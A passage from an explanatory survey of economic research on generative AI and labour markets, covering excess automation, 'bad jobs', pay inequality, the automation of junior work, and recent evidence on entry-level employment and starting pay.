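in sales. The firm that automates the task saves $30 but loses only its tenth of those sales, or $3.50, so it goes ahead. When all ten firms do this, each loses $35 in sales for every $30 it saves. Every firm would be better off if none had automated, but a firm that held back alone would lose the sales anyway and forgo the saving. This makes it a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which everyone's best individual choice leaves them all worse off.

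If AI cost only $30, the firms would save $70 per task and gain overall despite the lost sales, but they could still automate too much. In the main version of the model, where each further task is harder to automate than the last, many competing firms with these costs and losses would automate twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profits. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss in sales.

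The model has one industry and one period, and its basic version holds wages fixed. It also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend some, there is less excess automation, and if displaced workers find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little.

A more serious limitation is that the industry produces as much as before in the basic model. Revenue falls only because prices do, so customers get the same goods for less money. The paper counts the fall in profits and wages but not this gain to buyers. It acknowledges the omission when it discusses more productive AI, but the omission affects the basic model too. The argument shows convincingly that firms can compete away their profits by automating, but it is less convincing as evidence that society as a whole becomes poorer, unless the fall in spending also leaves people and machines idle.

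Lower wages correct part of the problem because they reduce what firms save by automating. In the example with ten firms, automation stops being profitable once the wage falls from $100 to about $72.50. Above that wage, each firm still ignores nine tenths of the sales it destroys, so firms continue to automate too much. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff can't fully solve this either, because most of the lost sales fall on rival firms. The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $31.50 in this example.

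### When AI makes passable work too easy

So far, the firm has chosen to automate, but workers can also start using AI themselves. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) shows how this can leave both them and their employer worse off. Its model fits average-quality AI particularly well because it assumes that AI makes satisfactory work much easier and careful work only a little easier.

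Suppose a researcher writes reports worth $100 to the firm if they are good and nothing if they aren't. Careful work always produces a good report, and quick work does so seven times in ten. The firm can see whether a report is good but not how hard she worked. It would take $30 to make up for the effort of careful work and $15 for the effort of quick work. Other work would pay her $15 more than it would take to make up for its effort.

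The firm pays her only for good reports and can't fine her for bad ones. At $50 per good report, careful work leaves her with $20 after effort. Quick work earns her an average of $35, which also leaves her with $20, so $50 is just enough to make care worthwhile. In general, the payment has to be at least

(cost of careful work − cost of quick work) / (1 − chance that quick work succeeds)

Now a chatbot reduces the burden of careful work to $28 and that of quick work to $8. At the old rate, the worker does better by rushing. The firm would have to pay $66.67 per good report to make careful work worthwhile for her again. It prefers to pay a flat $23 and accept quick work.

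| Per report | Careful, before AI | Careful, with AI | Quick, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $50 | $66.67 | $23 |
| Worker's gain after effort | $20 | $38.67 | $15 |
| Firm's profit | $50 | $33.33 | $47 |
| Total gain | $70 | $72 | $62 |

Careful work with AI would create the most value, but the firm would have to give too much of it to the worker. After the switch, her gain falls from $20 to $15 and the firm's profit from $50 to $47. She keeps all her tasks but has less pay and less responsibility. Fahn and colleagues call this a move from a good job to a bad one.

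A firm that foresaw this would ban the chatbot if it could. But it often can't tell whether a worker has used it, and at any given rate of pay the worker is better off using it. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which employees often used personal AI tools for work, whether or not their firm had bought a subscription.

The outcome depends heavily on the worker's outside option. If other work would leave her $40 better off, the firm would have to pay her $70 before AI just to keep her, more than enough to make working carefully worthwhile. With AI it could pay $68 and she would still work carefully, so the good job would survive and the firm would gain $2. Strong alternatives also reduce the waste from rent dissipation, because a claims handler who could produce 72 elsewhere should leave her job to a machine that costs 70.

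Those alternatives can get worse as AI spreads. In a version of the model with job search, good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer vacancies, and unemployed people take longer to find work. That lowers everyone's outside option and makes more firms switch to bad jobs. Total employment can also fall. Fahn and colleagues assume that firms make take-it-or-leave-it offers, but they expect good jobs to survive more often where workers can bargain, because a firm that must share the gains from cutting rents has less reason to cut them.

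The central assumption is plausible but may not remain true. Fahn and colleagues base it on studies in which AI helped weaker performers most in writing and customer support. Checking for AI's unpredictable mistakes still takes care, which supports their view. But if AI becomes reliable enough to make careful work almost effortless, the gap between careful and quick work will narrow and good jobs will become cheaper to provide. Firms could also make rushing riskier by using AI to inspect the work, a possibility the model leaves out.

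Fahn and colleagues don't test the model, but researchers could check its predictions. Among workers with weak alternatives, performance pay should become less common and pay differences within the same job should narrow, even where people appear to be doing the same tasks as before.

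## Who loses when AI does average work?

Suppose two support agents bring in $60 an hour for a shop. One earns $30, the other earns $20, and the owner keeps $10. An AI assistant then makes the weaker agent almost as good as the stronger one. Together they now bring in $70 an hour, but the shop could easily replace either of them, so each earns $24. The pay gap between the agents has disappeared, but the workers' share of the income has fallen from 83 percent to 69 percent, and the owner's income has more than doubled to $22.

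Pay could also become much more unequal while workers' share rose. If the stronger agent were the only person who could fix the assistant's mistakes, her pay might rise to $45 while her colleague still earned $20 and the owner $10. Workers' share would then rise to 87 percent.

Economists therefore measure the two kinds of inequality separately. A common measure of inequality among workers is the *90-10 ratio*, the pay of someone who earns more than 90 percent of workers divided by the pay of someone who earns more than only 10 percent. The labor share measures the division between workers and owners. (The line between them is blurred, since many workers own some shares through their pensions.)

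### A tool for weaker workers, a rival for average ones

Early studies of generative AI mostly found that it helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between better and worse writers on professional writing tasks. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied support agents whose AI assistant was trained on successful colleagues' conversations. Novices picked up those colleagues' practices from the assistant, and their productivity rose most. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials that reviews this research, cites a 2024 study of online sales agents in which inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones.

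Later results are more mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which AI raised the productivity of less educated participants more, although the more educated still did better on average. The paper also cites a study of management consultants in which AI improved the weaker half's work by about 43 percent and the stronger half's by 17 percent on tasks it could do well. But on a task beyond AI's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. When entrepreneurs in Kenya received open-ended business advice from AI, the gap between strong and weak performers widened.

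*Verified, not generated* offers a plausible explanation: AI narrowed gaps between weaker and stronger users when it supplied expertise the weaker ones lacked, or when its output was reliably good. It widened those gaps or did harm when users had to judge for themselves which output to accept. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly finds that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, and more skilled people gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

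These studies measured productivity, but a worker's pay can fall even as her productivity rises. Suppose shops pay agents $2.30 per answer. A veteran answers 14 questions an hour and a novice answers 8, so they earn $32.20 and $18.40 an hour. An AI assistant raises the veteran to 15 answers and the novice to 13. If there are as many novices as veterans, every shop has the assistant, and shops spend the same total on answers as before, the price of an answer falls to about $1.81. The novice's pay rises to $23.49 an hour, and the veteran's falls 16 percent to $27.11.

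Her leverage falls too. If she quit and a novice replaced her, the shop would now lose two answers an hour instead of six. The novice's position is better than before but not strong. Gains like these may partly reflect "delegation to the tool" (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*), and an employer has little reason to pay a novice extra for work that any other novice could get from the same software.

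AI that works alone can have the opposite effect on pay gaps. Suppose each resolved complaint is worth $10 to the shop. A weak agent resolves 60 percent of complaints, an average one 70 percent and a strong one 90 percent, so their work is worth $6, $7 and $9 per complaint. If a chatbot can resolve 70 percent at almost no cost, the strong agent adds only $2 per complaint beyond what the chatbot provides, and the other two add nothing. The work of all three is now worth less to the shop, which would pay only the strong agent. This assumes the shop must give each complaint either to a person or to the chatbot. If it could recognize the chatbot's failures and pass them to a person, even the weak agent could resolve some of them.

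### Which tasks AI takes

In most jobs, AI takes over some tasks and leaves others. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on whether the remaining tasks are harder or easier than the automated ones.

Their theory assumes that a worker with a given level of expertise can do every task at or below that level but none above it, and that everyone in a job must do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can do the job. If software removes the easy tasks, people spend more of their time on the hard ones, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, and their competition lowers pay.

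Two American office jobs illustrate this. Computers took over much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018, with opposite results. (Pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation.)

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Number employed in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Number employed in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |

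Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving people to reconcile accounts and solve problems. Handheld scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and price calculations that used to require training, which left people to count and stock shelves.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. To avoid judging the expertise in each task themselves, they used the wording of official job descriptions, treating rare words from a recognizable field, such as plumbing or engineering, as signs of expertise. They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks that each occupation had lost and gained. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ), its pay rose by about 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. Occupations that gained tasks, whether easy or hard,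 tended to employ more people.

The pattern in pay is convincing, but the explanation for employment is less certain. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each one did more work, so employers needed fewer. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price. Their results also describe occupations rather than individual workers. A clerk in 1980 who was good at filing but bad at solving problems may have lost her job, which would have raised the average pay of those who stayed.

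Which tasks the chatbot takes could therefore matter more to the support agent than how many it takes. If it answers the routine questions, she needs to be good at disputes, and the shop can't replace her with just anyone. But almost anyone could do her job if the chatbot decides the disputes and she reads its decisions to customers.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI will take the easy tasks first. Earlier software could only follow rules that somebody had written down, whereas AI learns from examples and can acquire skills that experts can't explain. A task's difficulty also depends on who does it. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but the expert part of an editorial assistant's job, so good AI proofreading could help the professor and hurt the assistant. The effect on one job can also reverse over time. Inventory systems took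 over most of the thinking in Amazon's warehouse work, and robots may now take over the lifting, which would leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

### A model in which pay gaps shrink

AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this "simplification" and estimates its effect on pay across the American economy. In the paper's model, workers have five kinds of skill, choose among 93 groups of occupations and learn on the job, and AI can speed up their work, automate tasks or simplify them.

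Simplification helps only people who aren't fully qualified. On the model's seven-step scale, a worker whose skill is two steps below a task's requirement is about 16 percent less productive than if she met it. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, her shortfall shrinks to about 4 percent. Fully qualified workers get no direct benefit and face more competition.

In the paper's moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent and the 90-10 ratio falls by 24 percent. The ratio falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario and 33 percent in the rapid one. Inequality falls because of simplification and would rise slightly without it. In the moderate scenario, faster work raises average wages by 22 percent and automation raises them by 8 percent, while simplification lowers them by 3 percent because people who do easier tasks learn less.

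Strong verbal skills lose the most value in the model, while manual and mathematical skills hold their value best. Total pay shrinks in office administration and in business and finance, and grows most in building maintenance and construction. The effects vary widely among older workers, because some have spent decades building skills that hold their value and others have spent decades building skills that lose it.

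The same model implies that income shifts from workers to owners. Before AI, workers receive all of an occupation's revenue. After AI takes over 22.4 percent of the work, the average across tasks in the moderate scenario, they receive only about 80 percent under the paper's formula. Inequality among workers falls by about a quarter, but about a fifth of the occupation's revenue moves to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on. Althoff and Reichardt study only wages, and they list leaving out capital income as a limitation of the model.

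Three language models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-4o, rated 19,530 tasks from an official database of occupations. For each task, they estimated how much time AI would save, whether it could complete at least 90 percent of the work alone, and how far it would lower the skill required. In the moderate scenario, they estimated that AI would save 25 percent of the time on average, and the most common reduction in skill was one step out of seven.

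Using old AI models to rate what newer ones can do is odd, but the ratings agree well with earlier ratings by people, and the time savings are similar to those in experiments. Job advertisements provide a more independent test. Since 2022, advertisements in the occupations that the models predicted AI would simplify have required less and less expertise compared with others, with no such trend before. However, employers may also write differently now that AI drafts many of their advertisements. The simplification scores still deserve the most doubt, because the whole fall in inequality depends on them and the experiments that support them mostly used tasks that AI does reliably.

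The 28 percent rise in wages is less secure than the fall in inequality, because it assumes that everyone adopts AI without losing any output. Using survey data from 2024, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adopting it uses up about a quarter of a worker's output, and slightly more for people who learn slowly. With that loss included, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. The loss is probably smaller now, because AI has become easier to use since 2024. But the average gain can still disappear where AI is hard to use well, as it was in the refund disputes.

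The model assumes a competitive labor market, where firms must pay workers everything they add to revenue after the cost of AI. Real employers often pay less, as Byambasuren found when measuring these markdowns in German manufacturing. A constant markdown wouldn't change the model's percentages, because wages would still rise in step with productivity. But the forecast would be wrong if AI widened the markdown, and simplification could do that by making skilled workers easier to replace.

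Take the claims handler who earns 75 (in thousands of dollars a year) and has an outside option of 50. AI raises her output from 100 to 110. It also makes the work simple enough that the firm could hire someone less skilled in her place and earn 30. Nash's rule then gives her

50 + 0.5 × (110 − 50 − 30) = 65

so her pay falls by 10 even though her output has risen by 10. Under the outside option principle, her wage would instead rise to 80. The firm would already earn 30 from her at that wage, so it would gain nothing by replacing her.

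The less skilled person gains under either rule because she can turn to a new employer. Bargaining could therefore reduce inequality among workers even more than the model predicts, but partly by lowering skilled workers' pay and raising profits. Rents already differ between groups of workers, and their loss could increase inequality if firms automate the jobs that pay less educated people well.

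The model also has no unemployment. Some occupations lose more than half of their workers, but in the model every displaced worker finds other work.

### Why cheap junior work can shrink a profession

Many careers pay badly at first and well later, and people accept the low pay because junior work teaches them what senior work requires. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that so-so automation of junior work can make such careers less attractive and leave the whole economy poorer.

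In their model, people work for two periods. They can choose a career with a ladder, as a junior in the first period and a senior in the second, or work that needs no experience and pays 1 in each period. The number α, which is more than one half, measures how much senior work matters in production. If χ is the cost of a machine that does one junior's work, then wages on the ladder are

junior wage = χ or 1 − α, whichever is lower

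senior wage = α × ((1 − α)/junior wage)^((1 − α)/α)

Cheaper junior work makes seniors more productive, so their pay rises as junior pay falls. But people value money more when it comes early, so they divide senior pay by R when comparing careers. R is the *gross interest rate*, the amount that $1 saved in the first period becomes in the second. The table uses α = 0.6 and R = 1.5, which is an interest rate of about 2 percent a year if a period lasts twenty years.

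| | No automation | Machine 1% cheaper | Machine 10% cheaper | Machine 50% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior wage | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.360 | 0.200 |
| Senior wage | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.952 |
| Total pay | 1.000 | 1.00003 | 1.004 | 1.152 |
| Lifetime value | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.835 |

With a 10 percent saving, total pay over a career rises by about 0.4 percent, but the career's lifetime value falls by about 1.4 percent. At this interest rate, the machine must be about 39 percent cheaper than a junior for the career to be worth as much as it was without automation.

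Fewer people then choose the career. Each person on the ladder earns these wages multiplied by their ability, and they enter if

ability × (junior wage + senior wage/R) > 1 + 1/R

Before automation, anyone with an ability above 2.08 enters. The 10 percent saving raises that threshold to 2.11. Someone with an ability of 2.1 now chooses other work, where she produces 2 over her lifetime instead of 2.1. The choice makes sense for her because she gets more of her pay early, but the economy loses 0.1. Someone with an ability of 3 still enters and produces about 0.01 more than before. If that gain is typical of those who still enter, total output falls when more than about one in ten potential entrants choose other work.

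As the saving shrinks, the benefit shrinks much faster than the harm. When the saving is 1 percent instead of 10, the gain in total pay is about a hundred times smaller, but the drop in lifetime value is only about eight times smaller. Fewer than one in 800 people leaving would then be enough to reduce output. This is why the paper's main result is that automating junior work always lowers long-run output if the saving is small enough. The proof also allows the interest rate to adjust, while the table keeps it fixed. In the standard task models, by contrast, even so-so automation adds a little to output.

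Workers who are already senior gain. They started on 0.40, before machines did junior work, and now earn 0.644 instead of 0.60. Output rises at first because the economy still has all the experienced people who trained before automation, and it falls only when they retire. Everyone who moves from junior to senior work after them is worse off than earlier generations.

In Asriyan and colleagues' model, automating junior work can reduce output even though everyone can borrow and all markets are competitive. The result doesn't depend on firms underinvesting in training because other firms can poach the people they train, which is the usual worry about junior work. The outcome is efficient in the narrow sense that no policy could prevent the fall in output without hurting somebody, such as the current seniors. If machines took over senior work instead, junior pay would rise, more people would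 enter, and output would grow even if the saving were small.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the interest rate. Asriyan and colleagues use 10 percent a year when they apply the model to industrial robots, because few people can borrow cheaply against a future salary. That is about what Americans pay for a personal loan. At that rate, the 10 percent saving would reduce lifetime value by about 7 percent rather than 1.4 percent.

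The paper estimates that robots could do about 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior ones. If robots cut costs by 30 percent, the model predicts that they raised output by 2.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent if people had ignored the timing of their pay. So even in this model, robots probably did more good than harm. But most of that gain is unpaid work at home by people who left the labor force, and GDP rises by only about half a percent. The model also predicts that an extra 4.5 percent of people would stop working. Between 1980 and 2019, the share of American men aged 20 to 59 who weren't working rose by 4.6 percentage points. The predicted effect is probably too large, because robots alone would explain nearly all of that rise, which had many other causes.

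The paper also compares American industries from 1970 onward, which differed in whether robots could mainly do young workers' tasks or older workers' tasks. Where exposure to robots was tilted one standard deviation more toward the young, employment fell by about 10 percent more after 1980, the workforce grew older, and individual workers' pay rose faster from year to year. All of this fits the theory. But employment would also fall and the workforce would also age if firms stopped hiring juniors who still wanted the jobs. The steeper rise in pay is better evidence, because the theory specifically predicts it.

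### Fewer first jobs since 2022

Generative AI may be doing the same to office work, and much faster. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks several million American workers through the records of the payroll processor ADP, and ranks occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025.

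Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, as in the hiring freezes Gartner found in customer service. Young people already in those jobs weren't leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. The decline among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

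Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, doubt that AI was the main cause. They point out that almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganized their work around it. They blame interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), Iscenko and Millet date the turning point to months before ChatGPT's release.

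Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede part of the point about timing in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. When they control for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably account for at least some of the earlier fall. But the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI.

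The August 2026 edition of *Canaries* tests this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows how many percentage points further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth.

| After allowing for | Extra fall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
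| All three | 8 |

Interest rates make no difference in this test, but the test isn't decisive. Its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss ways that rising rates hurt software firms in 2022. But the gap kept growing after rates leveled off and then fell, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

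Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant. AI is particularly good at what people learn in college, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. It may also correctly remove other effects, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

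The pandemic also complicates the timing, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and some of the later decline only undid that boom. By November 2022, however, they had returned to about their earlier position relative to other occupations, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it.

The size of the effect nationwide is much less certain. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. So the decline looks real for young people in office industries,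 but 19 percent is a poor estimate for young Americans in general.

Other researchers are also divided. A Brookings review, written before the August edition, found the evidence inconclusive and called claims about harm to particular groups premature. Two analyses from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis differ in emphasis. *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) blames a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, which is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes 45 percent of the fall in young people's employment rate, and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate, to changes in demand for AI-related jobs. Both could be right, because firms that are hiring few people anyway may be quickest to leave a vacancy unfilled if AI can do some of the work.

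The career model predicts that junior pay will fall until there is a job for every young person who still wants one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no such fall. Starting salaries for young people show no clear relationship with AI exposure, and differences in pay growth are small compared with differences in employment. However, their data leave out bonuses and overtime, and Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín concluded in 2025 that AI was already lowering wages. If salaries have held steady, young people are losing the chance to start these careers rather than deciding against them. The shortage of experienced workers that the model predicts would still follow, but young people would not have chosen anything better.

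## What do pay and job moves since 2022 show?

Researchers disagree about whether pay has held steady in the jobs most exposed to AI. ADP's payroll records don't show a drop, but other data suggest that starting pay in these jobs has fallen by about a tenth compared with other jobs.

Pay and job moves can reveal a loss of leverage that doesn't show up in employment figures. Suppose every online shop gets a chatbot that could do part of the support agent's work. Her shop probably won't cut her $23 an hour, but it may offer the next agent $21. Other shops advertise fewer jobs, so she gets fewer offers. If her employer skips her yearly raise, she is less likely to quit over it. If agents have lost leverage, then, new hires should earn less, fewer agents should move to other employers, and pay should have less effect on whether they quit, even if as many agents are working as before.

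Lower pay and fewer job moves can each have a harmless cause. For example, people change jobs less often after a raise. But a raise wouldn't explain falling pay, so the two changes together are stronger evidence of weaker bargaining power than either alone. If more people also ended up without work, layoffs would be a likely explanation.

### Lower starting pay and fewer moves

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) found lower pay and fewer job moves, with no rise in the number of people leaving work. They studied American industries that depend heavily on office work, such as information, finance and professional services. Median hourly wages for 431 occupations from 2018 to 2025 came from a government survey. Data on pay and job moves up to June 2026, for about 1.7 million combinations of firm, occupation and city, came from Revelio, which compiles online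 résumés and job advertisements.

Their exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that language models can do or speed up. They fixed each job's score before ChatGPT's release, so later changes in the job couldn't affect it. They then compared pay changes after 2022 between more and less exposed occupations in the same industry or, in the Revelio data, in the same firm.

The results therefore show only how pay in some jobs changed relative to pay in others. Suppose an insurer started both claims handlers and maintenance workers on $30 an hour in 2022. By 2026, after adjusting for inflation, it starts handlers on $31 and maintenance workers on $34. The handlers' starting pay has risen, but it has fallen about 9 percent relative to the maintenance workers'. This comparison can't show whether AI held down the handlers' pay or raised the maintenance workers' pay. If AI had lowered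 everyone's pay by the same percentage, the comparison would show no effect.

The table compares a job at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

| Outcome | Period | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Workers leaving their employer each year | 2023–2026 | −3.0 points |
| Workers moving straight to another job | 2023–2026 | −2.8 points |
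| Workers leaving without a new job within 90 days | 2023–2026 | −0.2 points |

The last difference is too small to distinguish from zero, and the government survey shows no significant difference in employment. Before ChatGPT, just under 10 percent of workers moved straight to another job each year, so a drop of 2.8 points is more than a quarter of all such moves. (People who lose a job may be slow to say so on a professional profile, so the résumé data could understate joblessness.)

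Pay for new hires fell more than the median wage did, as expected if employers seldom cut current employees' pay. In the government survey, the gap reached 6.7 percent in 2024 and then narrowed to 4.9 percent, but in the Revelio data, the gap in starting pay has kept widening.

Revelio partly estimates starting pay by combining job advertisements with salary websites, visa applications and a household survey. The advertisements record what firms offered, so the 8.7 percent figure is more reliable than the 10.8 percent figure.

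### Remote work, interest rates and who gets hired

Changes in remote work could also have affected pay after 2022, because many jobs exposed to AI are easy to do from home. Azar and colleagues therefore allowed pay to follow a different path in occupations that employers had often advertised as remote before ChatGPT. Their estimate of the fall in starting pay changed little.

Azar and colleagues also considered interest rates, which Iscenko and Millet blame for the decline in entry-level jobs. If higher rates make a firm cautious about all its hiring, comparing two occupations within that firm removes the effect. But a firm might cut back on programmers in particular, so they ran stricter tests that compare people in the same occupation and allow for whatever happened to that occupation in each firm and each city.

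The remaining difference between branches is their mix of specialties. Two branches may employ people under the same occupational code, but one may have more people in a specialty that AI does well. For a given difference in exposure, starting pay falls nearly twice as much in the strictest test as in the main one, so a nationwide slump in certain occupations is an unlikely explanation. However, the strictest test relies on fine distinctions between specialties, which résumés may record imprecisely.

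Adjusting for new hires' sex, race, education and experience shrinks the fall in starting pay by only about 6 percent, so a shift toward hiring people who typically earn less explains little of it.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Azar and colleagues weight some occupations in the government data more heavily to make the more and less exposed groups more alike. The wage gap between the groups then averages about 4.6 percent since 2023, but it is little more than 1 percent without the weights. A different method of calculating the weights increases the 4.6 percent gap by about half.

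The fall in starting pay was more than twice as large in firms with over 250 employees as in firms with fewer than 50. It was largest in the information industry, followed by finance and professional services. In administrative services, which include many call centers, it was small and not statistically significant. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, finds that large firms and those in technology and finance have also adopted AI fastest. This is evidence that AI contributed to the fall in pay, but only modest evidence, because Azar and colleagues don't know which firms used AI.

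Learning to use AI seems to help individuals more than it helps their occupation. People who list AI skills on their profiles start on about 8 to 9 percent higher pay than comparable colleagues who don't. Yet starting pay fell in the jobs where such skills became more common. This could be because a skill stops giving an applicant leverage once everybody has it. But people with AI skills may also differ in other ways that employers value.

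### Junior pay fell most

Revelio ranks positions by seniority, so a worker's rank can be separated from her age. The table shows the difference in starting pay between the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure.

| Rank | Average, 2023–2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −2.5% | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% | −1.8% |

The figures for senior positions are not statistically significant. In junior positions, pay fell in every age group, and the largest estimated drop was for those over 40. So the fall in pay is not limited to the 22- to 25-year-olds whose employment has declined. A 50-year-old in a junior job may have fewer other jobs to move to than a 25-year-old, but Azar and colleagues can't tell whether that is the reason.

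Job moves fell much more evenly than pay, with people at every rank and in every age group becoming less likely to leave. For junior workers, moving less while earning less suggests that they have weaker alternatives. The decline is harder to interpret for senior workers, because people whose pay has held up may be content to stay.

Average starting pay across all ranks fell by 10.8 percent in 2026, which is puzzling because that is more than it fell at any single rank. Differences between the samples may explain part of this. Firms may also have filled more of their exposed jobs at lower ranks, which would reduce the average even if pay at each rank stayed the same. But other evidence suggests that firms have been hiring fewer beginners into exposed jobs, which should have raised the average. So 7.5 percent is the safer figure for how much pay fell in a given junior job.

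### Does quitting depend less on pay?

The *separation elasticity* is the percentage by which departures fall when an employer pays 1 percent more. The average in this study is about 2.3. A smaller elasticity means that the employer has more monopsony power.

This is hard to measure because a firm that is losing staff may raise its pay to keep them. High pay would then coincide with many departures without causing them. Azar and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting occupations at random into two groups. They use a firm's pay in one group to predict how generously it pays the other, then estimate how much that predicted generosity keeps people from leaving.

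They also convert the elasticity into an estimate of how much of a worker's value she receives. The conversion assumes that higher pay attracts new workers as effectively as it keeps existing ones. If e is the separation elasticity, 1 percent more pay then enlarges the firm's workforce by 2e percent. This is the number called θ in the warehouse example, where an employer values its last worker at (1 + 1/θ) times her wage. Of each extra dollar she brings in, she therefore receives

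1/(1 + 1/(2e))

| | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Separation elasticity before ChatGPT | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Separation elasticity after ChatGPT | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Worker's part of an extra dollar, before | 79 cents | 91 cents |
| Worker's part of an extra dollar, after | 73 cents | 85 cents |

The elasticity fell by 43 percent in the most exposed jobs and by 28 percent in the least exposed. Azar and colleagues conclude that employers gained power over workers in exposed jobs. They emphasize that the gap between a worker's value and her pay grew by 75 percent in the most exposed jobs, compared with 38 percent in the least exposed.

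But the gap in exposed jobs grew so much in percentage terms because it was small to begin with. In cents, both groups lost about the same amount, so the conversion, taken literally, implies that employers' growing power lowered pay about as much in the least exposed jobs as in the most exposed ones. That growing power therefore can't explain why pay in exposed jobs fell relative to pay in other jobs. Azar and colleagues describe the conversion as an illustration and note that it may fail where workers bargain, so it doesn't rule out a larger loss of leverage in exposed jobs, though it provides no evidence of one.

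A fall at every level of exposure also suggests a cause that affected everyone. American employers were unusually short of workers in 2021 and 2022, so it was easy to quit over pay, but hiring has since slowed. The study controls for changes in how many people leave each occupation, but not for changes in how much pay matters to those who leave. Slower hiring could have caused much of the decline, including some of the larger drop in exposed jobs.

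The fall in job moves is better evidence of lost leverage, because it comes from comparing colleagues at the same firm in the same year. Job moves may have fallen because firms want less of the work that AI can do, because firms have become choosier about whom they hire for it, or because people in exposed jobs find it hard to switch to other work. Azar and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, but any of them would leave a worker with fewer offers to bargain with. Their data also can't separate the effect of employers using AI from the effect of employers having the option to use it.

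### Apollo's estimate

Edlich and Slok (2026), two researchers at the asset manager Apollo Global Management, reached a similar conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* using a different measure of exposure. They scored each occupation by how many of its tasks people had been observed doing with Anthropic's AI tools, giving important tasks more weight. They called an occupation highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5. The average score is 0.17, and only about 5.8 million workers, or 3.7 percent of the American labor force, are in highly exposed occupations.

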